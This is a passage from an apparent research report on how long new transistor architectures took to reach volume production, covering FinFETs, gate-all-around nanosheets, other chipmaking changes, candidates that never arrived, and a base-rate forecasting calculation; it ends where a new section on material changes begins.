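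The need to redesign circuits probably explains part of TSMC's lag behind Intel, but it cannot explain all of it, because TSMC's manufacturing process was still at an early stage when Marced spoke. It explains little of Intel's twelve-year delay, since Intel could redesign its circuits while it developed the process.

### The flat alternative

Hu's other proposal to DARPA, ultra-thin-body silicon on insulator, achieves much the same control without a fin, because its flat film of silicon is so thin that no part of it is out of the gate's reach. Kuhn's 2012 review gives a formula that allows a comparison with the fin. The drain's field reaches into the channel over a characteristic length λ:

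λ = √( (εSi / (N × εox)) × Tox × TSi )

Here εSi and εox are the permittivities of the silicon and the gate insulator, which measure how each responds to an electric field, TSi and Tox are their thicknesses, and N is the number of gates. The channel should be about six times as long as λ. If the channel is 26 nm long and the insulator is 1 nm of silicon dioxide, a film with one gate has to be about 6 nm thick, while a fin with two gates can be about 12 nm thick.

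Films that thin were not for sale when Hu proposed the idea. He told IEEE Spectrum in 2011 that the wafer maker Soitec had announced them about two years earlier, after Intel had chosen Tri-Gate. The thin film also made it difficult to apply strain and to get current in and out of the channel. A fin offers more channel width in the same space. In Kuhn's example, fins 50 nm high and 10 nm wide, repeated every 40 nm, provide 110 nm of channel width per 40 nm of chip surface, 2.75 times as much as a flat film.

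Intel's main stated objection to the thin film was cost. In The Register's *Intel's Tri-Gate gamble* (2011), Bohr repeated the company's estimates that Tri-Gate would add 2 to 3% to costs and the thin film 10% or more. These estimates come from a company defending its choice, and they leave out the cost of developing each process. Hu thought the thin film needed less development, in both manufacturing and circuit design, although each wafer cost several hundred dollars more. A company that makes many wafers can spread development costs across them but pays the higher wafer price every time, so he expected large companies to choose fins and some smaller ones to choose the film. He was roughly right, though the thin film found its market in optical and radio chips, not in processors.

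### How much was waiting?

The clearest period of waiting is the two years, or one node, between the 32 nm technology that Mayberry thought could use Tri-Gate and the 22 nm technology that did. Even those years count as waiting only if Intel could have kept to his schedule. Intel spent the three years from 2008 on development rather than waiting, and TSMC's similar experience suggests that this time was hard to avoid.

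The seven years from 1999 to 2006 are harder to classify. Moving to bulk wafers and adding strain and metal gates took effort, but Intel had little reason to hurry while planar transistors were still improving. When gate leakage became urgent, the company took its high-k transistors from working research devices to production in four years. The FinFET took five from a comparable point in 2006. A reasonable guess is that if the industry had needed FinFETs urgently, it could have had them in eight to ten years instead of twelve.

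In 1999, Intel and other large chipmakers were already researching new gate insulators, which later kept planar transistors competitive for years and delayed the FinFET. A forecaster who looked only at the FinFET would have missed this. So it is worth asking which improvements to the existing transistor are already in the laboratory, how many nodes each could add, and whether the new transistor will need them too. Forecasters should measure the new design's advantage against the next version of the existing one, because Intel says it based its decision on that comparison.

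Manufacturers' public statements are a weaker guide. In a public talk in 2009, a year after Intel chose Tri-Gate, Kuhn still rated multi-gate transistors and nanowires "high risk", and further improvements to strain and high-k gates "low risk".

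## How long did the next change, to gate-all-around transistors, take?

Samsung began producing chips with gate-all-around transistors in June 2022, 34 years after engineers at Toshiba presented a transistor whose gate surrounded its channel. TSMC and Intel followed in 2025. The change took 12 years longer than the move to FinFETs, measured from first working device to first production. But Samsung started production only about five years after researchers had fitted the new transistor into a modern manufacturing process, and Intel had taken about as long with the FinFET.

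### From a pillar to a stack of sheets

Takato, Masuoka and colleagues at Toshiba presented a surrounding-gate transistor in December 1988, a year before Hitachi's fin transistor, DELTA, according to the bibliography of a review article, *State of the Art and Future Perspectives in Advanced CMOS Technology*. Its channel was an upright pillar of silicon, so the current flowed vertically, and Toshiba's engineers proposed it for "ultra high density" chips. In 1990 Colinge and colleagues built a transistor with a horizontal channel, in a film of silicon on an insulator, and called it a "gate-all-around device".

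A single thin channel carries little current, so researchers at Samsung stacked several. They published this "multi-bridge-channel" transistor in 2003 and a sub-50 nm version in 2004. Samsung still used the name for the transistors it put into production in 2022. Other groups made the channels much narrower. The review lists a December 2008 paper on stacked nanowires 15 nm in diameter, although some chronologies date the first stacked nanowires to 2006.

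A gate controls a nanowire very well, but a nanosheet is wider and carries more current, which is why Samsung (2022) preferred nanosheets. In June 2017, Loubet and colleagues from IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries presented stacked nanosheets as a way to keep scaling beyond the FinFET. Samsung engineers described a 3 nm technology using these transistors in December 2018, three and a half years before the company began production.

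### How a factory makes nanosheets

1. Engineers grow alternating crystal layers of silicon-germanium and silicon on an ordinary wafer. The silicon will become the channels, and the silicon-germanium only holds them apart for now.
2. They etch the layers into narrow ridges and partly fill the trenches between the ridges with oxide.
3. They lay a temporary silicon gate across each ridge and line its sides with an insulating spacer.
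4. They cut away the ridge on both sides of the gate, which exposes the ends of the layers. A chemical that attacks silicon-germanium much faster than silicon then eats a short way into each end, and they fill the notches with insulator. These plugs are called inner spacers.
5. They grow the source and drain from the exposed ends of the silicon.
6. They remove the temporary gate and etch away the rest of the silicon-germanium, leaving the silicon sheets suspended between source and drain.
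7. They coat each sheet on all sides with a high-k insulator and then with metal.

Much of the gate-all-around process comes from the FinFET process, including the ridges, the oxide between them, the temporary gate and the grown source and drain. The review lists a 2015 paper by Lauer and colleagues on nanowire transistors made with "minimal deviation" from FinFET technology. In 2016, Barraud and colleagues reported stacked nanowires with inner spacers and a gate-last process.

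The new steps are growing the layers, making the inner spacers, freeing the sheets and filling the gaps between them. Without inner spacers, the metal between the sheets would sit almost against the source and drain, and the extra capacitance would slow the transistor. The spacers also protect the source and drain while the silicon-germanium dissolves. This matters most in p-type transistors, whose source and drain are often silicon-germanium too. The gaps are only nanometres high, and each must hold insulator and metal for the sheet above and the sheet below. Engineers fill them by atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time on every exposed surface, including the undersides of the sheets.

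A nanosheet's thickness is easier to control than a fin's because it is set by crystal growth, which is more precise than the etching that shapes a fin. Designers also regain much of the freedom to choose a transistor's effective width that they lost with FinFETs. Current flows along all four faces of a sheet, so three sheets 30 nm wide and 5 nm thick have an effective width of 3 × 2 × (30 + 5) = 210 nm. Making each sheet 1 nm wider adds 6 nm, whereas the effective width of Intel's first FinFETs could change only in steps of 76 nm. But the etch that separates the sheets works inwards from their edges, so the silicon in a wide sheet must withstand it for longer.

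### Samsung's first customers

Samsung announced "initial production" on 30 June 2022, starting with chips for high-performance, low-power computing, and planned to make phone processors later. It claimed up to 45% lower power, 23% higher performance and 16% less area than its 5 nm FinFET technology. Samsung quoted four suppliers of design software but named no customer. Smith (2022), in *Samsung Starts 3nm Production*, called the announcement "relatively spartan" and noted that it came on the last day of the quarter.

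About a year later, no company that outsources its chip manufacturing had confirmed using the node, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's First 3nm GAA Chip Found in Cryptominer*. Analysts found the first known product when they took apart a Whatsminer M56S++, a cryptocurrency-mining machine from the Chinese company MicroBT, as TechInsights' *Samsung's Groundbreaking 3nm GAA Process* describes.

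A mining chip is about the easiest product for an immature process. Tom's Hardware notes that such chips tend to be small and repetitive, with very little memory. Size matters because of yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, a simple estimate is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of defects per unit area. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a chip of 0.2 cm² yields 90% and one of 1 cm² yields 61%. A chip of 8 cm², about the size of the largest AI processors, yields only 2%, unless its designers include spare circuits that can replace faulty ones. Samsung could therefore sell mining chips from a process that was far from ready for large processors.

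Samsung's next known gate-all-around product, a smartwatch processor introduced in 2024, was also small. TechInsights' *Samsung SF3 (2nd Gen 3nm GAA) in Exynos W1000 Processor Confirmed* reported that it contained nanosheets. Samsung was reportedly struggling with 3 nm yields at the time, and Sohail's *Exynos W1000 Is Samsung’s First 3nm GAA Chipset* gave this as the probable reason for the delay of the company's Exynos 2500 phone processor.

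### TSMC, Intel and the position in late 2026

TSMC kept FinFETs for its 3 nm node and moved to nanosheets at 2 nm. The 2 nm node, N2, entered high-volume manufacturing at two sites in Taiwan in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Intel's 18A node, which combines gate-all-around transistors with power wiring on the back of the chip, also reached production in 2025. The first 18A processors, code-named Panther Lake, went on sale in laptops in January 2026.

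N2 has grown quickly. It provided 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (TSMC, 2026, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*) and 8% in the third (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Total revenue in the third quarter was $46.7 billion, of which wafers were only part, so N2 brought in at most about $3.7 billion. *TSMC's 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026) reported that one plant was already processing 20,000 wafers a month in July. *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* (Wang, 2026) reported that customers had submitted four times as many finished designs for N2 as for 3 nm at the same stage.

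Samsung has moved on to its own 2 nm technology, which it uses for its Exynos 2600 phone processor. TuttoAndroid's *Ecco i chip del futuro* (2026) names Tesla as the first large confirmed customer for Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas. Matei's *Exynos 2700 enters mass production but Samsung is still unsure* (2026) reports that the next processor, the Exynos 2700, was in mass production by October 2026, but that Samsung had not decided whether to use it in the Galaxy S27 Ultra. TSMC's shortage of 2 nm capacity may bring Samsung more business. Lee's *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (2026) reported on 2 December that Amazon and Google were considering Samsung as a manufacturer.

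Outsiders know little about yields. TSMC told investors in January 2026 that N2 had started "with good yield" but gave no percentage. For A14, the node after N2, it said in July that nearly 90% of its 256-megabit memory test chips worked, two years before planned volume production. TSMC's gross margin offers indirect evidence about N2. It fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of N2. TSMC had warned in July that the node would reduce the margin by 3 to 4 percentage points, so the modest fall gives no sign of serious trouble. Samsung's position is less certain. Liang (2026) wrote in October, in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, that the company's recovery as a contract manufacturer depended on competitive yields and stable output at Taylor.

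### Does adoption date from 2022 or 2025?

The date for gate-all-around transistors is 2022 if the criterion is the first volume production of any chip. TechInsights' *MicroBT KF1978E ASIC Miner Samsung SF3E GAA Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* describes the mining chip as the first high-volume use of these transistors. The FinFET's date of 2011 also marks first volume production.

But the two events differed greatly in importance. Intel put its first FinFETs into its main line of PC processors, while Samsung's first gate-all-around transistors went into a niche product whose maker did not advertise them. Chip designers could also choose between Samsung's new transistors and TSMC's FinFETs at the same nominal node, and a great many chose FinFETs. TSMC's 3 nm node accounted for 24% of its wafer revenue in 2025, when the company's total revenue was $122 billion. Soft Machines, too, associates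 the change with TSMC's 2 nm node and does not mention Samsung's earlier one.

The year 2025 is the better end date for forecasting when most designers of advanced chips will be able to use a new transistor. The earlier date marks only when a factory could first make the transistor well enough to sell a product.

The three-year gap between Samsung and TSMC is similar in length to the FinFET's lag of three to four years, but it has a different cause. In 2011 TSMC had no FinFET process ready, whereas by 2020 it was developing gate-all-around transistors and had decided to use FinFETs for one more generation.

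### The intervals

| Starting event | Year | Years to Samsung's production (2022) | Years to production at TSMC and Intel (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba's surrounding-gate transistor | 1988 | 34 | 37 |
| Gate-all-around device on insulator | 1990 | 32 | 35 |
| Samsung's multi-bridge-channel transistor | 2003 | 19 | 22 |
| Stacked nanowires | 2008 | 14 | 17 |
| Nanowires made with a near-FinFET process | 2015 | 7 | 10 |
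| IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries nanosheets | 2017 | 5 | 8 |

If stacked nanowires date from 2006, their intervals become 16 and 19 years.

A fair comparison with the FinFET has to start both clocks at a similar stage of development.

| Stage reached | FinFET, to 2011 | Gate-all-around, to 2022 | Gate-all-around, to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working device | 22 years (from 1989) | 34 years (from 1988) | 37 years |
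| Sub-50 nm device | 12 years (from 1999) | 18 years (from 2004) | 21 years |
| Device combined with up-to-date manufacturing methods | 5 years (from 2006) | 5 years (from 2017) | 8 years |

Samsung's 2004 device is only loosely comparable to Berkeley's 18 nm one, because "sub-50 nm" does not establish that Samsung's was as close to production size. Intel's 2006 Tri-Gate and the 2017 nanosheets are more comparable, because both combined a new shape with manufacturing methods that factories already used or were about to adopt. Counting gate-all-around development from 2015 instead of 2017 would also be reasonable, and would add two years.

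### Why the older idea arrived later

Gate-all-around transistors took 34 years to reach leading-edge chips, but engineers did not spend all that time developing them. Leading-edge chips used planar transistors for the first 23 years and FinFETs for the next 11. FinFETs solved the same problem with fewer new manufacturing steps, so chipmakers had little reason to take on the harder gate-all-around design until FinFETs began to reach their limits. TSMC used FinFETs for 10 or 11 years before switching to gate-all-around.

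The early devices also shared little with the eventual product except the surrounding gate. Toshiba's pillar stood upright, while production nanosheets lie flat in a stack. Several methods needed to make that stack, such as silicon-germanium growth and the gate-last process, first entered production to improve planar transistors. Factories then gained years of practice building gates around upright silicon by making FinFETs. Researchers who started from the FinFET process in 2015 had much less to invent than Toshiba's engineers had in 1988.

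Even the last five years were only partly due to the change of shape. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on the July 2026 call that it now takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, build the factories and reach high volume. A14 will be TSMC's second generation of nanosheets, so a new node takes about that long even when the architecture stays the same.

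## How long did other basic changes take, and which candidates never arrived?

Six other basic changes to leading-edge chips took 2 to 33 years to go from a first convincing demonstration to volume production. The two that changed the transistor's materials took 7 and 11 years, close to the FinFET's 12. But these figures cover only changes that happened. Chip engineers also expected tunnel transistors, carbon nanotubes and several other designs, but none had reached leading-edge logic by December 2026.

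### Six changes and their dates

The table counts time from two events: a demonstration that gave outsiders good reason to think the change could work, and a test on something like a product, such as a large memory chip.

| Change | Kind | First convincing demonstration | Product-like test | Volume production | Years from demonstration | Years from product-like test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
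| Strained silicon | Material | 1992 | 2001 | 2003 | 11 | 2 |
| High-k metal gates | Material | 2000 | 2006 | 2007 | 7 | 1–2 |
| Copper wiring | Wiring | 1993 | 1995 | 1998 | 5 | 3 |
| Backside power delivery | Wiring | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | 2 | 2 |
| Silicon on insulator | Wafer | 1978 | – | about 2000 | about 22 | – |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | Tooling | about 1986 | – | 2018–2019 | 32–33 | – |

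The last two rows are the least exact, and their starting points are much more primitive than the others.

**Strained silicon.** In 1992 a Stanford group led by Judy Hoyt showed that strain could make manufacturable transistors up to twice as fast, according to Weiss (2004). No company hurried to use it because, Hoyt said, ordinary shrinking still offered plenty of performance. Hu gave a similar explanation for the FinFET.

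The early method grew a film of silicon on silicon-germanium, which stretched the film across the whole wafer. *Fabrication and Analysis of Deep Submicron Strained-Si N-MOSFET's* (Rim, Hoyt and Gibbons, 2000) reported 75% higher electron mobility in strained channels than in ordinary ones. But the wafers cost more and had crystal defects that nobody could fully eliminate, according to *Usage of strained silicon for high-speed transistors* (Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, 2019).

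Intel found a different method by accident. Its engineers had put silicon-germanium into the source and drain of p-type transistors to lower their resistance, and the current rose more than their models predicted. Bohr recounts in *The Invention of Uniaxial Strained Silicon Transistors at Intel* that they eventually worked out that the material was squeezing the channel. Intel committed to this method in mid-2001, once it had the first yield results from memory test chips, and shipped products in 2003. The 11 years in the table therefore run from the demonstration of one method to the production of Intel's. Intel took only about four years to go from its own discovery in 1999 to shipping products.

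**High-k metal gates.** Chipmakers began looking for a new gate insulator in the mid-1990s. Bohr and colleagues write that for the first two years, every material Intel tried trapped electric charge, until the engineers switched to atomic layer deposition, which makes smoother films. A University of Texas group published measurements of very thin hafnium oxide in *Ultrathin hafnium oxide with low leakage and excellent reliability* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 1999). A year later, the group had working transistors that combined this oxide with a metal gate and had a subthreshold swing of about 68 mV per decade (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2000, *Characteristics of TaN gate MOSFET with ultrathin hafnium oxide*).

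Intel's memory chip with a billion of the new transistors worked in January 2006, and volume production began in the second half of 2007. The 2007 date is for the combination of high-k insulator and metal gate that became standard. NEC had already used a high-k insulator in its 55 nm technology, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Adoption of high-k materials and metal gates for high-speed transistors* (2019). *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane* (James, 2023) reports that TSMC adopted high-k metal gates at 28 nm, and that this technology provided 22% of its revenue by the end of 2012. TSMC was about four years behind Intel, similar to its lag with FinFETs.

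**Copper wiring.** Copper has about 40% less resistance than the aluminium it replaced, but its atoms leak into silicon and ruin transistors. In 1993, IBM researchers showed that they could build several layers of copper wire. They etched trenches in an insulator, lined them with a barrier that blocked copper, and filled them by electroplating. The wires did not connect to transistors, and IBM's factory engineers judged the method unfit for production, according to *One big wire change from 1997 still helping chips achieve tiny scale* (Edelstein, 2017).

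The project nearly ended there. According to IBM's *Copper interconnects*, the company's Vermont plant gave the researchers a list of nine obstacles and six weeks to show that they could overcome them. By 1995 a revised process, which formed the wires and the vertical connections between them together, had passed product-level tests. IBM shipped its first copper processors in September 1998. They ran at 400 MHz, compared with 300 MHz for the aluminium version.

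**Silicon on insulator** puts a layer of oxide under the transistors, which reduces the capacitance between them and the wafer so they switch faster. Researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT made working circuits this way in 1978, and IBM put the technology into server processors in about 2000. AMD adopted it a few years later, but it never became the standard. Intel never used it in its main processors, and most of the industry abandoned it when FinFETs on ordinary wafers took over.

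**Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography** prints circuit patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, against 193 nm for the light it partly replaced. NTT produced early EUV images in the mid-1980s. The industry's 1994 roadmap listed EUV as a key option, and Paolo Gargini, who chaired the roadmap for many years, expected "something decent" around 2010 (Semiconductor Digest's *Look Now for Answers in the Next Decade*). The light sources were too weak for a long time, and chipmakers learned to print fine patterns in several passes with their old machines. TSMC's first 7 nm process still used 193 nm light (James, 2017). Samsung and TSMC brought EUV into volume production in 2018 and 2019, eight or nine years later than Gargini expected.

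### Backside power delivery

On a conventional chip, power and signals share the layers of wiring above the transistors. Power enters at the top and loses voltage on its way down, and its wires take up room that signal wires could use. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the other side of the silicon.

To do this, a manufacturer builds the transistors and the signal wiring first, then bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer for support. The manufacturer then removes nearly all of the original silicon from the back, makes tiny vertical connections to the transistors, and adds the power wires.

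Intel demonstrated its version, PowerVia, on a processor core in 2023. It planned to sell PowerVia with gate-all-around transistors, but used FinFETs for the test so that it could find faults in the new wiring without debugging a new transistor at the same time. The two changes entered production together on the 18A node in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* calls PowerVia the first backside power network in mass production and reports that the technology passed its reliability tests without a failure, including 275 hours at 110°C and 85% humidity.

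Intel (2026) reports that the worst momentary drop in supply voltage is about a tenth of that on Intel 3, an earlier FinFET node, and that this lets a processor core run 5–6% faster. Blocks of circuitry take up 6–11% less area. Signals also have more room, so Intel could space the wires more widely in the lowest signal layers, and two of those layers needed up to 42% fewer processing steps. These savings offset part of the cost of the extra wiring on the back.

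Heat is a drawback because the thick silicon that used to spread it is gone. Intel reports that its follow-on process, 18A-P, reduces the temperature rise at high power density by up to 40% compared with 18A. An improvement that large suggests that 18A ran noticeably hot.

TSMC had finished developing A16, its first node with backside power, by August 2026 and planned mass production for the fourth quarter, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC Completes Development of 1.6nm A16 Process; Mass Production Set for Q4*. In November, *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026) still listed A16 as a 2026 target with no revenue yet. If TSMC meets the target, it will be about a year behind Intel. *TSMC, Intel, and Samsung battle over backside power delivery below 2nm* (Fan, 2026) reports that Samsung is also investing heavily in the technology.

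The two-year interval for backside power looks short because it starts late in the technology's development. Intel's first public demonstration was already close to a product, so the comparable FinFET milestone is the 2009 memory chip, which also came two years before production.

### Which changes resemble a new architecture?

High-k metal gates are the closest match. They replaced the part of the transistor that does the switching, and Intel had to reorder its manufacturing steps to build them. Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, called them the biggest change in transistor technology since the late 1960s. But circuit designers had much less to redo than with FinFETs, so seven years is probably a little short for a change in the transistor's shape.

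Strained silicon is a weaker match because Intel added it to a transistor that otherwise stayed the same. Weiss reports the company's figures as 15–20% more speed for 2% more manufacturing cost. It still took 11 years from the Stanford demonstration, though a change that cheap should arrive faster than a new architecture. The delay suggests that manufacturers had little interest in it in the 1990s.

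The copper and EUV timelines are less useful for forecasting new transistors. IBM could develop copper wiring without redesigning the transistor underneath, while chipmakers could not use EUV until other companies had built a new kind of light source and a machine around it. EUV's three decades are relevant to a new architecture only if that architecture also depends on a tool that does not yet exist.

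Backside power is hard to classify because it doesn't change the transistor's shape but requires designers to lay out circuits differently and factories to learn to bond and thin wafers. Some stacked-transistor designs also require those manufacturing skills.

### Does everything take ten years?

*The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan, 2017) reports Gargini's rule of thumb that "everything takes 10 years". He says universities and laboratories need about ten years to find a solution, and manufacturers and equipment makers then need about five more to bring it to market. He thinks extra money buys more people and equipment, but not more time.

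People use at least three versions of this rule, with different clocks:

- Gargini's full version gives 15 years from the start of research to the market.
- In the Semiconductor Digest report, he counted from the start of research and got at least ten years. His examples were strained silicon, from the early 1990s to the early 2000s, and high-k metal gates, from the mid-1990s to shortly after the mid-2000s.
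- Two industry speakers at a conference course in 2015, whom McLellan remembered as coming from IBM, counted ten years from academic success to volume production. Their examples were FinFETs and copper.

Intel began producing FinFETs 14 years after Berkeley's DARPA contract, which fits the first version well, and 12 years after the p-type device, which roughly fits the third. Copper fits the third version badly, since it took five years from the first multilevel wires by IBM's own dates, and the interval reaches ten only if counted from IBM's research in the 1980s. Gate-all-around transistors took 19 years from Samsung's stacked device of 2003, longer than any version allows.

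The start date is so flexible that almost any technology that arrived can be made to fit the rule. The rule is more useful for deciding what will *not* arrive soon, which is how the speakers in 2015 used it. They argued that the 5 nm node would still use something very like a FinFET, and that none of the academic ideas presented that morning, which included tunnel transistors and carbon nanotubes, would be ready before about 2025. They were right about both. Leading manufacturers used FinFETs at 5 nm in 2020, and neither tunnel transistors nor carbon nanotube transistors are in production now.

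### Candidates that have not arrived

The most advanced nodes in production in late 2026 all use silicon nanosheets. The table lists designs that researchers once proposed, or still propose, for the same role. Several of its dates and results come from papers listed in *State of the Art and Future Perspectives in Advanced CMOS Technology*.

| Candidate | Start date | A leading result | Status in late 2026 | What stopped or delayed it |
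|---|---|---|---|---|
| III-V channels | mid-2000s, for modern logic | 50 nm gate-all-around transistors (2015) | Radio and optical chips | Crystal defects on silicon, leakage, weak p-type transistors |
| Germanium channels | early 2000s, for modern logic | Nanowire circuits with a swing of 64 mV per decade (2015) | Only as a silicon-germanium alloy | Leakage, poor interface with the insulator |
| Tunnel transistors | 2000 | Swing of 35 mV per decade at the best point (2018) | Research | Too little current when on |
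| Negative-capacitance transistors | 2008 | Working circuits with 14 nm FinFETs (2017) | Research | Disputed physics, unreliable gains |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1998 | 16-bit processor with over 14,000 transistors (2019) | Research | Purity, placement, electrical contacts |
| Vertical transistors | 1988 | Gates shorter than 15 nm (2015) | Flash memory | Hard to connect, unlike existing processes |
| Forksheets | 2017 | Working transistors (2021) | Development | Ordinary nanosheets still improving |

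III-V semiconductors combine elements from two columns of the periodic table, as in indium gallium arsenide. Electrons move through them much faster than through silicon, but their atoms are spaced differently, so crystals grown on a silicon wafer tend to fill with defects. They also make much better n-type transistors than p-type ones, and logic needs both. Germanium is better suited to p-type transistors. Pure germanium channels have not reached leading-edge logic, but TSMC put a silicon-germanium alloy into its p-type channels at 5 nm.

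Tunnel transistors are designed to beat the limit of 60 mV per decade. Electrons pass through the barrier instead of climbing over it, so the current can shut off more sharply. The record of 35 mV per decade applies only at one point on the current-voltage curve, and tunnelling lets through so few electrons that circuits would run slowly.

Negative-capacitance transistors are another way to try to get below the same limit. In the formula for the swing, the 60 mV is multiplied by (1 + Cd/Cox), which normally exceeds 1. A ferroelectric layer in the gate, whose internal charges shift in a way that amplifies the gate voltage, can in theory make the effective Cox negative. If Cd/Cox were −0.3, the swing would be 60 × 0.7 = 42 mV per decade. Hu presented this transistor to several hundred chip designers in 2016 (Merritt, 2016, *FinFET's Father Forecasts Future*). A year later GlobalFoundries had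 working circuits made with ferroelectric FinFETs. But researchers still disagree about whether the improvements they measure come from negative capacitance, and whether the effect would persist at processor speeds.

In 2017 Gargini predicted that carbon nanotubes would "eventually be crowned as the new long-term switch" if engineers solved the manufacturing problems. Some nanotubes behave like metals and never switch off, so a chip with billions of transistors needs almost all of these removed. The remaining tubes must also lie straight and evenly spaced. The 2019 processor, built at MIT, worked partly because its designers chose circuits that could tolerate some metallic tubes. Its transistors were far larger than those in commercial chips.

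Vertical transistors stand the channel upright, so the gate's length takes up no room on the surface. IBM and Samsung promoted a version for this reason as recently as 2021. But the design has not reached leading-edge logic chips, because one end of the channel is buried underneath, where it is hard to wire, and because horizontal nanosheets could reuse most of the FinFET process. Upright channels became standard in flash memory, which has a simpler, more repetitive layout.

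It is too early to count forksheets as failures. They are nanosheets with an insulating wall between the n-type and p-type transistors, which lets the two sit closer together. The wall covers one edge of each sheet, so the gate covers only the other three sides. imec, which developed the design, still treats it as a possible step between nanosheets and stacked transistors.

### What the missing cases do to a forecast

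Gargini's examples of the ten-year rule and the first table in this section are subject to survivorship bias because they include only completed changes. They leave out tunnel transistors, which have still not reached leading-edge chips 26 years after the silicon device of 2000, and nanotube transistors, which have not done so after 28.

The bias can also affect categories that count as successes. Wafer-wide strain never reached volume production at Intel, although in 2004 Weiss found specialists who expected it to enter production soon. It is missing from the record because "strained silicon" succeeded in another form. Similarly, Toshiba's upright transistor of 1988 counts as the start of a success if the category is gate-all-around transistors, but as the start of a 38-year wait if the category is vertical logic transistors.

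One remedy is to use lists that people wrote before they knew the outcome. IEEE Spectrum's *The Amazing Vanishing Transistor Act* listed four expected changes when only one of them, strained silicon, was on sale. The other three (high-k insulators, metal gates and double gates) all arrived. The industry's 2004 roadmap had a longer list of "technology boosters", and Takagi names six of them. Strained silicon was already in production, and ballistic transport, in which electrons cross the channel without scattering, is too much a matter of degree to score. Of the other four, metal gates and multigate transistors became standard, ultrathin silicon on insulator came into niche use, and metal source and drain junctions did not replace the usual doped ones. None of Gargini's three candidates from 2017 (tunnel transistors, negative capacitance and nanotubes) has reached leading-edge chips so far,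 although nine years is a short wait for this industry.

These lists are tiny and overlap, so the scores are not probabilities, but they do suggest that the kind of change matters. Cleavelin (2002) expected non-planar transistors in 7 to 12 years and a new kind of switch in 12 or more. Intel's FinFET arrived after nine years, while the new kind of switch still has not arrived after 24.

A forecaster who revisited a 2021 essay on AI hardware four years later reached a similar view. The forecaster wrote that novel nanotechnologies have a very bad base rate, and that the essay had allowed for this, but not enough. It had also put too much weight on there being ten possible solutions to one problem, when the most boring solution usually wins.

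Every adopted change to leading-edge logic in this section, like FinFETs and nanosheets, kept the channel made of silicon, or mostly silicon, and kept switching it by raising and lowering a barrier. Most of the candidates that never arrived would have replaced either the channel material or the way the switch works. On this evidence, stacked silicon transistors have a better chance of adoption than channels made from atom-thin materials, even if laboratory results for the two look equally good.

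## What base rate do so few cases support?

The two completed changes of architecture suggest that the next one will take about 15 years to go from a working transistor of competitive size to volume production, with an 80% range of 4 to 51 years. Adding two changes of transistor material narrows the range to 5 to 24 years, but the narrower range is valid only if those changes are comparable with a new architecture. All these figures assume that the industry eventually adopts the design, and they change a lot if the time is measured from a different event.

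### Forecasting from comparable cases

People usually forecast a project from its own details, which psychologists call the inside view. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the alternative, the outside view, which relies on how comparable projects turned out. In *The outside view*, Collins gives a procedure from Lovallo and Kahneman (2003): choose a reference class, find the distribution of its outcomes, and decide where the new case belongs in that distribution.

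There is no single correct reference class. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023), Kahneman suggested choosing more than one and comparing the results. If the results disagree, the forecaster needs to think further.

Old technology forecasts have a mixed record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. A panel later judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, according to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Kott found in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* that 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 were quite accurate overall. Accuracy varied widely between fields in both sets.

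Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy, with quantitative methods and shorter horizons doing better. That is some reason to calculate a base rate even with very little data. Farmer and Lafond (2016), who studied forecasts of technology costs, argue that a forecast needs at least error bars and preferably a full distribution of outcomes.

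### From two intervals to a range

The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the natural logarithm of each interval. Logarithms suit waiting times, which cannot be negative, because they treat taking twice as long and taking half as long as equally large errors.
2. Find the mean of the logarithms, m, and their standard deviation, s. The median forecast is exp(m).
3. Calculate the range for the next case:

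range = exp(m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n))

Here n is the number of cases. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the next case differing from the average, and the 1/n allows for error in the average itself.

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the true spread of the intervals were known, the multiplier for an 80% range would be 1.28. But a forecaster with two cases has to estimate the spread from a single difference, which could be small by luck. The multiplier is therefore larger when there are fewer cases. Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* gives 3.078 for two cases and 1.638 for four.

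FinFETs took 12 years, from Berkeley's p-type device of 1999 to Intel's production in 2011. Gate-all-around transistors took 19 years, from Samsung's stacked device of 2003 to its production in 2022. The logarithms are 2.485 and 2.944, so m is 2.715 and s is 0.325. The median is exp(2.715), or 15.1 years. For the range:

3.078 × 0.325 × √1.5 = 1.225, and exp(1.225) = 3.4

Dividing and multiplying 15.1 years by 3.4 gives a range of 4.4 to 51 years. A forecaster who ignored the small sample and used 1.28 would get 9 to 25 years, which is far too confident. Two cases support so little that the range at 95% confidence runs from about five weeks to 2,400 years.

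Ranking the intervals is a cruder way to check the t-distribution's result. If the next interval comes from the same process as the other two, it is equally likely to be the shortest, the middle or the longest of the three, so it has a one-in-three chance of exceeding 19 years. The t-distribution also gives exactly one in three.

### Adding two changes of material

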